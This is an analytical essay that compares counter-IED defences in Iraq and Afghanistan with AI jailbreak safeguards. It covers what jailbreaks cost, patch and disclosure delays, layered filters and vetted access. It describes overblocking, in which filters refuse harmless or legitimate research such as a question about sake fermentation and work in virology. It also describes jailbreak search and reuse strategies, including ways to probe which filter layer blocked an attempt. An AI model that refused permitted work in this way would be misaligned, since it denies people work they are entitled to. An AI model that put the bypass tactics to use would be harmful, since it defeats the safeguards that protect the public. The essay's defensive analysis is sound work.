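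They had estimated that the defences prevented 849 attacks from causing casualties. At one casualty per attack, the benefit is $8.5 billion, or about 10% of the $80 billion spent. At 1.5 casualties per attack, which they thought more realistic, the benefit is about 15% of the spending. By these figures, the coalition paid between $63 million and $94 million for each casualty it avoided.

The estimate assumes that without the spending, the danger to coalition troops would have risen as fast as the danger to the Afghan police did. It therefore includes only the rise in danger that the defences prevented after 2006. It leaves out whatever protection they already provided by then, although explosions caused casualties about 30% of the time when they hit coalition forces and about 75% of the time when they hit Afghan army units without coalition support.

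If coalition troops would otherwise have fared as badly as those Afghan units, the defences prevented nearly 7,000 attacks from causing casualties. The same method would then give a return of 90% to 130%. This assumption is too generous, because coalition troops already had some armour in 2006, but it shows how much the result depends on the comparison used.

The calculation has other errors. It counts every wound as equal to a death, which inflates the return. Two omissions lower the return: bombs that jammers stopped without anyone noticing, and any benefit in Iraq from equipment whose cost the calculation seems to include. Trebbi and his co-authors call their figures conjectures. The defences probably cost more than this standard would justify, but it is unclear by how much.

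### The price of breaking a leading model

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, puts a price on AI safeguards. Timm and his co-authors collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team tried the attacks on four models in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

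Running every attack on every harmful request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI worked in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half of these, FAR.AI tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

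| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | More than $14,200, if one exists |
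| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | More than $14,200, if one exists |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average cost per jailbreak at $58 for Grok across all areas and $24 for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI calculated these averages by dividing its total spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those FAR.AI found may be slight variations on the same idea. The $58 is also not the cost of a jailbreak that works in every area, since no attack was universal for biology on any of the four models.

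The estimates in the last column are more useful. They assume an attacker who tests random combinations on eight requests each, then tries the promising ones on 103 more to make sure they are reliable, and stops at the first that passes. The cost is roughly:

price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

By this measure, cyberattacks were the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed, at $206, although they were the cheapest by the average. Breaking Gemini also costs more than the advertised $300. The models still rank in the same order, and the weaker two remain very cheap to break.

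The $14,200 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would, so a random search would take more than 300 attempts on average to find one that does. The bound doesn't show which of the two models is stronger, or whether $15,000 would be enough to break either.

These prices cover only what the developer charges for using the model, not the attacker's time, replacement accounts or the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so most people would pay more. An expert with the toolkit would pay less, because on Grok 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which have beaten many defences that withstood fixed attacks. It also did not check whether the answers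 were accurate, so a jailbreak could count even if its answers would not have worked.

Newer results measure something different from these prices, so they do not replace them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. That is an average of about 71 and 18 attempts per success, though one success is much less than a universal jailbreak. Google's newer model still seems easier to break than OpenAI's.

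### What safeguards cost a developer

The practical version of Anthropic's first jailbreak filter added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. The January 2026 design uses 3.5% as much computing power as the pair of classifiers it replaced. If that pair still added about 24%, the new filter adds less than 1%. The saving applies to every exchange, so it matters more to a busy service than most one-off costs.

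Searching for weaknesses takes more computing power. If an hour on an A100 chip costs $1 to $2, OpenAI's 700,000-hour search for jailbreaks cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. That is roughly 50 to 100 times FAR.AI's lower bound on an attacker's spending, but OpenAI can spread the cost over all its users.

The harm to wrongly refused users is harder to measure in money. Anthropic's latest filter refused 0.05% of live traffic in testing, or one exchange in 2,000. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that would be 50,000 refusals a day, nearly all of them presumably of harmless requests. Fable 5's wider safety margin affected many more people, because it sent requests to an older model in up to 5% of sessions at launch. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was one of them. He said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the filter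 treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology question.

Gleave thinks developers can leave wide safety margins in biology but not in cybersecurity. Malicious code can look much like ordinary system software, and programming tools bring in much of the companies' revenue. A company that blocked every borderline request would lose some of its best customers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones, which could make it easier to compare how much they overblock.

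Bounties are small compared with these sums. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a complete jailbreak of its prototype filter. But a bounty attracts reports only if people can make them safely. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they discover. As the strongest models become harder to break, a working jailbreak becomes more valuable to criminals, and a bounty has to compete with what those criminals would pay.

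Staff probably cost much more, though companies publish little about it. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards appear to have taken over a year of repeated testing and improvement. Employing 20 people on this work at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost a developer $10 million a year. Filters don't help with open-weight models, so their developers may have to pay for experiments with the training itself. Gleave estimates that one such experiment costs about $100,000 for a small model and $2 million for a larger one.

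One failure can cost more than any of these. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic's users lost access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July because of a single cybersecurity jailbreak. Going nearly three weeks without its newest public model almost certainly cost the company far more than paying a bounty for the same jailbreak would have.

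### Finding a bypass and reusing it

FAR.AI's prices are for finding a jailbreak. Once someone has found it, others can copy it for almost nothing, so the cost per person depends on how many use it before the developer blocks it:

cost per person = F / (u × L) + r

F is the cost of finding the jailbreak, u is the number of new people who use it each day, L is the number of days until the developer patches it, and r is what each person pays to use the model. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 100 new people use it each day. If the developer patches it after ten days, 1,000 people have split the cost and each one's share of F is $14. If the developer patches it after one day, the share is $140.

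Fast repair can therefore add as much to an attacker's work as a stronger filter does. Attackers who share a jailbreak also make the developer more likely to notice it, because more people use it. Someone who keeps it secret has to do all the work of finding it, but may be able to use it for much longer.

Sharing a jailbreak for an open-weight model has no such drawback, because the developer can't patch copies that people already have. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they reused one short piece of text. However much effort that jailbreak took to find, the effort per person will keep falling as long as people use those copies.

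Easy reuse matters more for AI jailbreaks than it did for bomb designs, because each new bomb needed parts and someone to plant it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, has proposed rating a jailbreak's severity partly by how easy it is to deploy, much as Anthropic's severity scale does (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A jailbreak that took an expert a month to find could still rate as severe if anyone could use it afterwards.

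### Whom a high price deters

A price of $14,000 would deter most people who are just curious and many petty criminals, but it would hardly matter to a government or to an extortion gang that can steal data from 200 organisations at once. Attackers with money may still lack the skill or the time. Gleave says even a determined expert needs weeks to break the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three 40-hour weeks of that work at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, but few people can do it.

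Groups can get around a shortage of experts by having one capable member teach the others, which makes attacks easier for them. The Cognitive Revolution cites Cambridge research which found that the jihadist group Boko Haram trained members of different cells to jailbreak AI models.

A high price for breaking a model prevents harm only when the attacker needs an ability that no cheaper model has. UK AISI points out that people can run open-weight models for only the cost of computing power, and FAR.AI's testers have never needed more than a few hours to break a leading one. Suppose a criminal expects to make $20,000 with an open-weight model and $25,000 with a stronger hosted one. The stronger model is worth only $5,000 more to him, so instead of paying $14,000 to break it, he will commit the crime with the open-weight model.

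Gleave nevertheless now thinks defenders can have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. For the previous decade he mostly argued that attackers had the advantage, and his change of mind carries some weight because his organisation breaks safeguards for a living. He remains pessimistic about requests that could be either harmful or legitimate, which include much of cybersecurity.

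Money was never the bombers' main constraint. JIEDDO wanted to make bombs so costly and risky that insurgents, as one of its directors put it, "would move on to something else". Shell reports that the number of bomb attacks per casualty in Iraq rose from five to 20. At $265 a bomb, the cost of parts per casualty rose from about $1,300 to $5,300, which insurgents could still afford. Shell thinks US forces did better at increasing the risk to insurgents. Over 18 months in Iraq, operations that JIEDDO supported killed or captured 691 people whom the military considered important targets, though the effect of these operations is hard to separate from that of the troop surge and the local truces.

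For most AI misusers, the nearest equivalent is the far smaller risk of losing an account. Gleave says resellers make bans cheap to evade. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open Claude accounts, but he says everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would raise the price of each new account without forcing users to prove who they are. If an attacker typically lost ten accounts before succeeding, and forfeited $100 with each, the deposits would add $1,000 to the cost of the attack. That is several times what it cost to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but less than a tenth of the lower bound on the cost of finding one for Fable 5.

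## How quickly defenders repair a defeated safeguard

Deposits and bans make a jailbreak more expensive to find. Developers can also make it less valuable once found, by repairing the safeguard quickly. The time during which a bypass works after an attacker finds it, called the exposure, has three parts:

exposure = days until the defender learns of the bypass + days until a fix exists + days until the fix reaches everyone

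Suppose a developer takes ten days to learn of a jailbreak, three to fix the filter and one to deploy the fix, so the system is exposed for 14 days. Halving the time it takes to learn of the jailbreak would cut the exposure to nine days, while eliminating the time spent on fixing and deployment would cut it only to ten.

Shorter exposure matters more if a jailbreak spreads. If one person uses it on the first day, two on the second and so on, people will use it 105 times in 14 days but only 45 times in nine days. In this example, cutting the exposure by about a third prevents more than half of the use.

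Developers can take a long time to discover a jailbreak if they review only a small sample of conversations. Suppose people use a jailbreak 100 times a day, and the developer reviews one conversation in 1,000 at random. Even if reviewers always recognise the jailbreak, they will take ten days on average to come across it. If only one person uses it, once a day, the average rises to almost three years. Random review is therefore a poor way to find a careful attacker, so developers also need account-level monitoring and reports from outsiders.

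### Refitting jammers and measuring results

For an army, the longest delay can be the last one, installing the fix on every device. If technicians could reprogram or refit 500 of JIEDDO's 37,000 jammers a day, they would need 74 days to reach them all. The table uses the same assumed times for an army and an AI developer to learn of a bypass and to devise a fix.

| | Days to learn | Days to fix | Days to deploy | Exposure | Exposure if learning takes half as long |
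|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| 37,000 jammers | 10 | 3 | 74 | 87, for the last vehicle | 82 |

The army in this example would gain far more from faster refitting than from better intelligence. Real refits could also require new parts, such as the kits for a single frequency band that the military ordered in 2010.

When a bomb exploded beside a vehicle with a jammer, the crew knew immediately that the jammer hadn't stopped it, but not why. The bomber might have changed frequency or used a wire, or the jammer might have been broken. JIEDDO needed consistent records from many attacks to know which countermeasures were failing, and for years it did not have them.

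In October 2009, more than three years after the Pentagon set up JIEDDO, William Solis of GAO told a House subcommittee that the organisation had neither a means nor reliable data to judge how well its work was succeeding. GAO was examining 56 of JIEDDO's 497 initiatives, and for some of them nobody collected data in the war zone because the designers had not planned for it properly. The Pentagon also had no complete list of its projects against IEDs, since JIEDDO and the armed services kept separate databases, so one office could have been working on a problem that another had already solved.

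Solis also reported that some initiatives bypassed some or all of the main steps in JIEDDO's review process. Skipping a review may have got equipment to troops sooner, and it is a reasonable choice when bombs are killing people every week. But it also removed a chance to ask how anyone would know whether the equipment worked.

In a report the following year, GAO recommended that JIEDDO plan from the start how to measure each initiative's results, including unexpected ones. JIEDDO acknowledged the weakness in 2010. It created an evaluation division, and its analysts helped units in the field plan what data to collect. JIEDDO declared the problem solved in August 2014, three months before the Afghan bomb records end.

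According to GAO, JIEDDO deployed initiatives faster on average in 2010–2012 than in 2007–2009. But the share of Afghan bombs that exploded did not fall over those years, and JIEDDO still lacked a reliable way to tell which initiatives were worth deploying.

### Repair times for hosted AI products

A developer can update a hosted model for every user at once, but cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The best-documented repairs from 2025 were quick. In July 2025, the US government's CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other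 websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

The security company Aurascape reported another ChatGPT flaw on 4 August 2025. It says OpenAI confirmed the problem the same day and patched it within two weeks.

Both repair times start when OpenAI received the report, so they leave out the time before anyone noticed the flaw, which can be much longer. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that does online research for users, in February 2025. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported in September that the company had patched a flaw in the tool that could have exposed users' email. An attacker could have had up to seven months to find the flaw first.

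These cases probably also make repairing a jailbreak filter look easier than it is. CAISI's attack depended partly on ordinary software faults, which an engineer can find and correct in a particular piece of code. A jailbreak usually has many possible wordings, so it is harder to tell when the developer has fixed it. Companies also have more reason to publicise a fast repair than a slow one, and Aurascape's account comes from a press release promoting its product.

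If testers find a bypass before launch, defenders can fix it before the public is exposed to it. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety attempted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent. Sixteen of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and engineers used the findings to write fixes before the launch.

From May to August 2025, OpenAI also worked on its safeguards against biological misuse with the UK AI Security Institute. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product's software, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained classifiers.

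By the end, testers set off many warnings while developing a universal jailbreak. OpenAI had turned off account bans for them, but it would probably have banned an ordinary user before that user finished the jailbreak. OpenAI is describing its own safeguards here, though it also reports the institute's view that they had become substantially stronger.

A developer also has to check that the fix works. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness, but no outsider confirmed it, so the repair time is unknown.

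OpenAI said it would keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after release. It also said it reproduces each reported jailbreak, applies a fix and tests again. The automated attacks could shorten the first delay, because the company doesn't have to wait for a user or researcher to reveal a weakness.

### Learning a new filter from one example

After seeing a jailbreak, a developer needs a fix that also stops variants of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter could learn to do this from very few examples. The researchers used six jailbreak methods against three models of the time, each with a classifier that checked users' requests.

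For each method, the researchers started with as few as one successful jailbreak. A language model summarised how the jailbreak worked, then wrote about 1,000 similar ones for different harmful requests. The researchers trained the classifier on these and on harmless conversations. They set its threshold so that the system would refuse about as many requests as before and couldn't stop attacks simply by blocking more of everything.

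After retraining on one example of each jailbreak method, the classifier cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of variants it had not seen by 93.6%. If a jailbreak originally worked half the time, these reductions would leave success rates of 0.2% and 3.2%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would then have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once with the original kind and a 96% chance with a variant.

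The researchers also had a language model write text patterns that a program could use to recognise each jailbreak. After a single example, these patterns cut the success rate of the original kind of jailbreak more than fifteenfold, but they were much worse than the retrained classifier at stopping variants. Fixes tied to particular wordings can do very well in a test that repeats the reported attack and still let similar attacks through. Generating more variants for training greatly improved the classifier, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

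The study was an early demonstration, and its conditions favoured the defender. Peng and colleagues wrote the new variants themselves, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way past it. The classifier's low rate of false refusals may also be partly due to its training, which included harmless conversations from the same collection used to test it. Most importantly, the study assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the event. It therefore shows that a developer can repair a safeguard quickly after recognising a jailbreak, but not how to recognise one sooner.

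### Bounties and incentives to report

A bounty gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to tell the developer, but its rules affect when they report it. Anthropic's top payment of $15,000, for instance, required answers to all ten forbidden questions. Such a rule focuses testers on the most serious failures. But if a programme pays only for complete success, someone who has answers to four questions has a reason to keep quiet while working on the other six. A smaller payment for partial jailbreaks would bring earlier warnings, though the developer would also have to sort through more weak reports.

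A company can also invite selected testers instead of waiting for volunteers. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifiers and to Claude at different stages of development. The researchers found several prompt injection attacks and a new universal jailbreak.

0DIN, which collects reports of AI vulnerabilities, counted 130 working bypasses for one Claude release, 91 for a later one and 11 for the newest, which it tested in June 2026. It presents this as evidence that Anthropic blocks more techniques with each release. The trend is encouraging, but the fall from 91 to 11 may exaggerate the improvement, because 0DIN found the 11 on the newest model's first day and would probably have found more with longer testing.

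After the government forced Fable 5 offline, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, argued that jailbreaks are a permanent cat-and-mouse game. He told Fortune that the normal response is to inform the company and let it patch the problem. That advice is sensible if the company has a working channel for reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say AI companies generally lack one.

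### A jailbreak marked as resolved

The longest apparent delay involves a jailbreak called Inception. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers report security flaws to the companies affected. It notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It made the problem public on 25 April in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Most companies had 50 days to respond before publication, but X had 17.

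Almost the same wording worked on eight companies' products, so each company had to make its own repair. The notice rated the jailbreak low in severity on its own and said that various companies had changed their services to prevent it. But it included no statement from Anthropic and did not confirm whether Claude was still affected.

David Kuszmar, who had reported the Inception jailbreak, described it and others publicly in July 2026. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), he called for companies to slow deployment and be more open about their models' weaknesses. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, two of his seven methods had worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

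A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, Kuszmar tried Inception again. He says exactly the same prompts worked on Claude, and that the company did not answer his reports. If he is right, the jailbreak was working at least 16 months after the CERT Coordination Center first notified Anthropic.

This account comes from one researcher, who has campaigned for slower deployment, but anyone with the prompts could check its central claim. The jailbreak may not have worked throughout the 16 months, since Anthropic could have fixed it in one model and reintroduced the vulnerability in the next.

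The company may also have disagreed about what needed fixing. When Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 in June, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and provide meaningful help. By that standard, a prompt that overcame Claude's trained refusals but produced only widely available information would not be a jailbreak. That could justify giving the report a low priority, but marking it "resolved" would still be misleading if the prompt continued to work.

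Peng and colleagues found that even simple text patterns can stop many repeats of a known attack, so a failure on the original wording is harder to excuse than a failure on a variant. Leaving reports unanswered may also discourage other researchers from sending them. Researchers who expect no answer can publish the jailbreak, which helps attackers as well as defenders, or withhold it. If they withhold it, the developer still doesn't know what to repair, and anyone else who discovers the jailbreak can keep using it.

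## Which defensive designs held up longest

A patch that blocks only the reported wording of a jailbreak fails when someone rewords it. It acts on one known signature, like the Navy's Acorn jammer, which covered one set of frequencies. A defence can instead act on a whole class of attack, on the damage an attack does, or on the people behind it. That choice affects how long the defence lasts, because it determines what the adversary has to change. Insurgents could change a trigger frequency more easily than they could replace a skilled bombmaker, which took time.

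### Armour and larger charges

Armour limits the damage from a bomb however it is set off, so nobody has to find the bomb or identify its trigger first. In *Defeating the IED* (Carr, 2011), a Marine officer who had worked against roadside bombs in Iraq recalls that in 2003 the American military had almost no mine-resistant vehicles, and that its supply vehicles had traditionally been unarmoured. He rates better armour, mine rollers and closed-circuit cameras among JIEDDO's most effective programmes, ahead of more advanced technology.

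Shell credits armour and jammers together for the fourfold rise in the number of attacks per casualty in Iraq, but his figures don't separate their effects.

Bombers responded to armour with larger charges and with explosively formed penetrators. Armed Forces Journal's *The evolution of the IED* (2012) notes that these penetrators can pierce even the mine-resistant vehicles, on which the United States had spent $45 billion. But armour lost its value gradually. A larger charge takes more explosive and a bigger hole, and many bombers kept using smaller charges that armour could still stop. A jammer, by contrast, gives no protection against a bomb triggered by wire.

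Armour was less useful where troops could not drive. According to Carr, the heavy vehicles that worked in Iraq were poorly suited to Afghan terrain, and casualties per attack there climbed well above the rate in Iraq in 2009. Shell reports that Afghanistan went from one casualty per 14 attacks to one per 11 by 2010. Total casualties then jumped as commanders sent more patrols out on foot. Trebbi and colleagues found no clear rise in the share of explosions that hurt coalition troops, but they did not count how many people each explosion hurt, so casualties per attack could still have risen.

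Coalition casualties fell once Afghan forces took the lead in 2012, but IED attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124% that year. Much of the danger had moved to soldiers and police in ordinary pickup trucks, so counting only coalition casualties would have overstated how well the defences worked.

Armour also kept troops away from the people they were supposed to protect, including farmers who often knew where the bombs were. Shell describes soldiers confined to massive vehicles, driving fast or ploughing through those farmers' fields to avoid the roads.

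### Tips from residents

In *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025) measured the value of such knowledge using declassified Afghan records from 2006 to 2014, which include about 97,000 reports from hotline callers, passers-by and regular informants. They compared different weeks within each of 398 districts, adjusting for recent fighting and nationwide changes.

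In an average-sized district of about 64,000 people, a typical rise in IED tips (one standard deviation) was 0.6 extra tips a week. Troops found and cleared 10.7% more roadside bombs the week after such a rise. Such a district normally cleared about one bomb every four weeks, so the gain is roughly one more bomb every 40 weeks.

The paper translates this into one extra bomb for every 12 IED tips, but its main estimate of 0.041 extra bombs per tip implies one for about every 24. The table applies the same calculation to the published estimates for all four outcomes.

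| Outcome in the following week | Kind of tip | Tips per extra outcome | Rise over the average when tips increase by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside bomb found and cleared | About IEDs | 24 | 11% |
| Weapons cache found and cleared | About IEDs | 43 | 19% |
| Insurgent captured and detained | Any | 77 | 30% |
| Raid on a safe house | Any | 389 | 68% |

By these estimates, the previous week's tips account for only about 2% of the roadside bombs that troops cleared. The true share is probably higher, because troops must have acted on many tips within the same week. But the estimate could also be too high, because a new batch of bombs could lead to both more tips and more finds. Wright and colleagues adjusted for bombs that had recently exploded, but that adjustment would miss a batch that had not yet gone off.

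Shell reports that the share of bombs troops found and cleared rose from 40% in the earliest months of each war to 60% by the end of 2011. In Afghanistan, most of that improvement must have come before 2006, since the share of bombs that exploded hardly changed afterwards.

Residents gave more tips after insurgents hurt civilians, about one extra for every five or six such attacks. There was a similar pattern in a survey of more than 86,000 Afghans, about 45% of whom said they were very likely to report a roadside bomb. The figure was 11 percentage points higher among people who thought insurgents did too little to avoid harming civilians, and 9 points lower among people who thought the same of the government.

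Insurgents could therefore weaken this defence by treating civilians better, or by appearing to. The Taliban's code of conduct prohibited indiscriminate aggression towards civilians, and the group tried to blame the coalition for all kinds of civilian harm. Foreign troops could also weaken the defence by killing civilians, though Wright and his co-authors could not obtain the records they needed to measure that effect.

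### Raids on bomb-making networks

JIEDDO also tried to remove the people who paid for, built and planted the bombs. Investigators recovered biometric traces such as fingerprints from devices and combined them with other intelligence to identify suspects, and troops then raided them. Detonation rates in Afghanistan dipped in winter, when the best bombmakers were away in Pakistan, which suggests that removing skilled people can make bombs less reliable until others replace them.

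The strongest claim for these raids concerns Iraq. According to Shell, IED attacks there began to fall steeply in June 2007, and the raids that JIEDDO supported killed or captured 691 people over 18 months around that time. If all of them had belonged to the roughly 160 bomb cells that a senior defence official counted, the raids would have removed about four people per cell, enough to cripple many cells.

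Two other changes came at the same time. The surge was six months old and had raised US troop numbers by 15%. Shell also dates the Sunni tribes' growing cooperation with US forces to June 2007.

The tribes' decision to change sides is the most likely main cause of the fall in bomb attacks in Iraq. If the raids had been the main cause, bomb attacks should have fallen much further than shootings and mortar fire, but the House Armed Services Committee found that every other form of violence had also fallen sharply. Extra troops are not a sufficient explanation either, because IED casualties rose when the United States sent more troops to Afghanistan, where local fighters made no comparable switch. The two wars also differed in many other ways, however.

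Shell and Carr, who both served in these campaigns, reach a similar conclusion. Shell thinks the changed relationship between US troops and local people made the greatest difference. Carr credits politics and compares JIEDDO's task to stopping insurgents from using Kalashnikov rifles.

The raids probably still contributed, but nobody can give them a fixed share of the credit. A raid needs someone to name the bombmaker and enough troops to go after him. The tribes supplied many of the names, and the surge supplied troops. Many of the raids would have failed if either had been missing, so the same success can be credited to each.

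### Layered filters under continual attack

A jailbreak filter tries to stop a whole class of request, whatever the wording. Among practical filters, the one Anthropic described in January 2026 has the longest documented resistance, at 1,736 pooled hours without a full bypass. Fable 5's filters withstood more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing, but UK testers had already partly bypassed them in brief testing before launch.

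Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5. The attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and could restart or go back whenever a filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The company reported no successful jailbreak on longer and more realistic tasks, though it was testing its own product. It did not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. It therefore began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, so that it could link requests that were part of the same attack.

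When a filter works, it limits the user to what an older model can do. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 was answering the requests.

Adding a second filter can help enormously or not at all:

share of attacks that beat both = share that beat the first × share of those that also beat the second

Suppose each of two filters misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second also misses 5% of what the first let through, and 0.25% of attacks succeed. If the same attacks beat both, the second filter adds nothing and 5% succeed. If the second misses a quarter of what the first let through, 1.25% succeed, five times as many as if the failures were independent.

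Two filters are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence than if developers train them on the same examples. One might use the text of a conversation, for example, and another the model's internal activations or an account's history. Against roadside bombs, searches and armour also had different weaknesses. A well-hidden bomb could escape a search and a large one could defeat armour, but a large bomb was presumably harder to hide well.

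Layers also work better when attackers don't know which one stopped them. Suppose an attacker needs a different trick to pass each of two filters, and one guess in 20 works for each. If he learns only that an attempt failed, he needs 400 attempts on average to find both tricks. If he learns which filter blocked him, he can find the first trick in about 20 attempts, keep it, and find the second in about 20 more, for a total of about 40. Anthropic tells users whenever Fable hands a request to the older model, which is fair to honest users but also tells an attacker that a filter caught him.

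False alarms also add up. Two filters that each refuse 0.1% of harmless requests will together refuse almost 0.2%, unless they make the same mistakes. A developer who adds layers must therefore make each one more precise or annoy more customers.

### Effort matters more than capability

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether more capable models are harder to trick. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

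More capable models can be easier to attack. If a model understands a code or a rare language that a weaker monitoring program does not, an attacker can hold the whole conversation in it. The monitor then adds little protection, although the model may still refuse.

The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into building, testing and deploying defences. It based this judgement on its work with the companies and published no comparable figure for spending. The R² comes from a selected set of attacks and models released by October 2025, so it does not show how well each model would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

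Later evidence supports the institute's view. When FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, it broke two of them cheaply, while the others held up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found was to a known class of attack, and that other developers already used defences against each class. If so, the two weaker models mainly lacked defences that other developers had already shown how to build.

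### Vetted access to the riskiest capabilities

A security researcher and a criminal may ask for the same thing, so vetted access relies on information from outside the conversation. The developer checks who the customer is, then gives approved customers a version of the model with fewer restrictions.

As of November 2026, Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for defensive or biomedical work must apply through a verification programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted access to its cyber models for vetted researchers, governments and companies.

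The developer can also lift one restriction at a time. In June, Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version without the biology filters but with the cyber filters. Another option is to sell the model's output without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.1 through a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, but they cannot query the model directly.

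Checking identity outside the model matters because models are poor at it. The same September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Accepting a false claim could do serious harm. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and Axios reported that Mythos wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

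Honest researchers lose a lot if safeguards deny them access. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that even after the August changes, the public model still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an Anthropic exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, in which 13 of 16 participants estimated that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, graders rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

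The best-known failure of vetted access happened without a jailbreak. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it would release Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations through Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters (2026). They were still using it regularly when the story appeared two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

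SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one forum member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group reportedly located the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state security bulletin, describes Glasswing as relying on secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls, but the group reportedly got in through a vendor's environment.

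Extra layers can make an attack much harder, but each additional customer gives the attacker another opportunity. Suppose 40 organisations have access, and each has a 1% chance a month of leaking a working login. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 33% in a month and more than 99% in a year. Anthropic has since expanded its programmes, which helps more defenders but also creates more logins to steal. It can limit the harm from a stolen login by monitoring approved customers too, and by closing misused accounts quickly.

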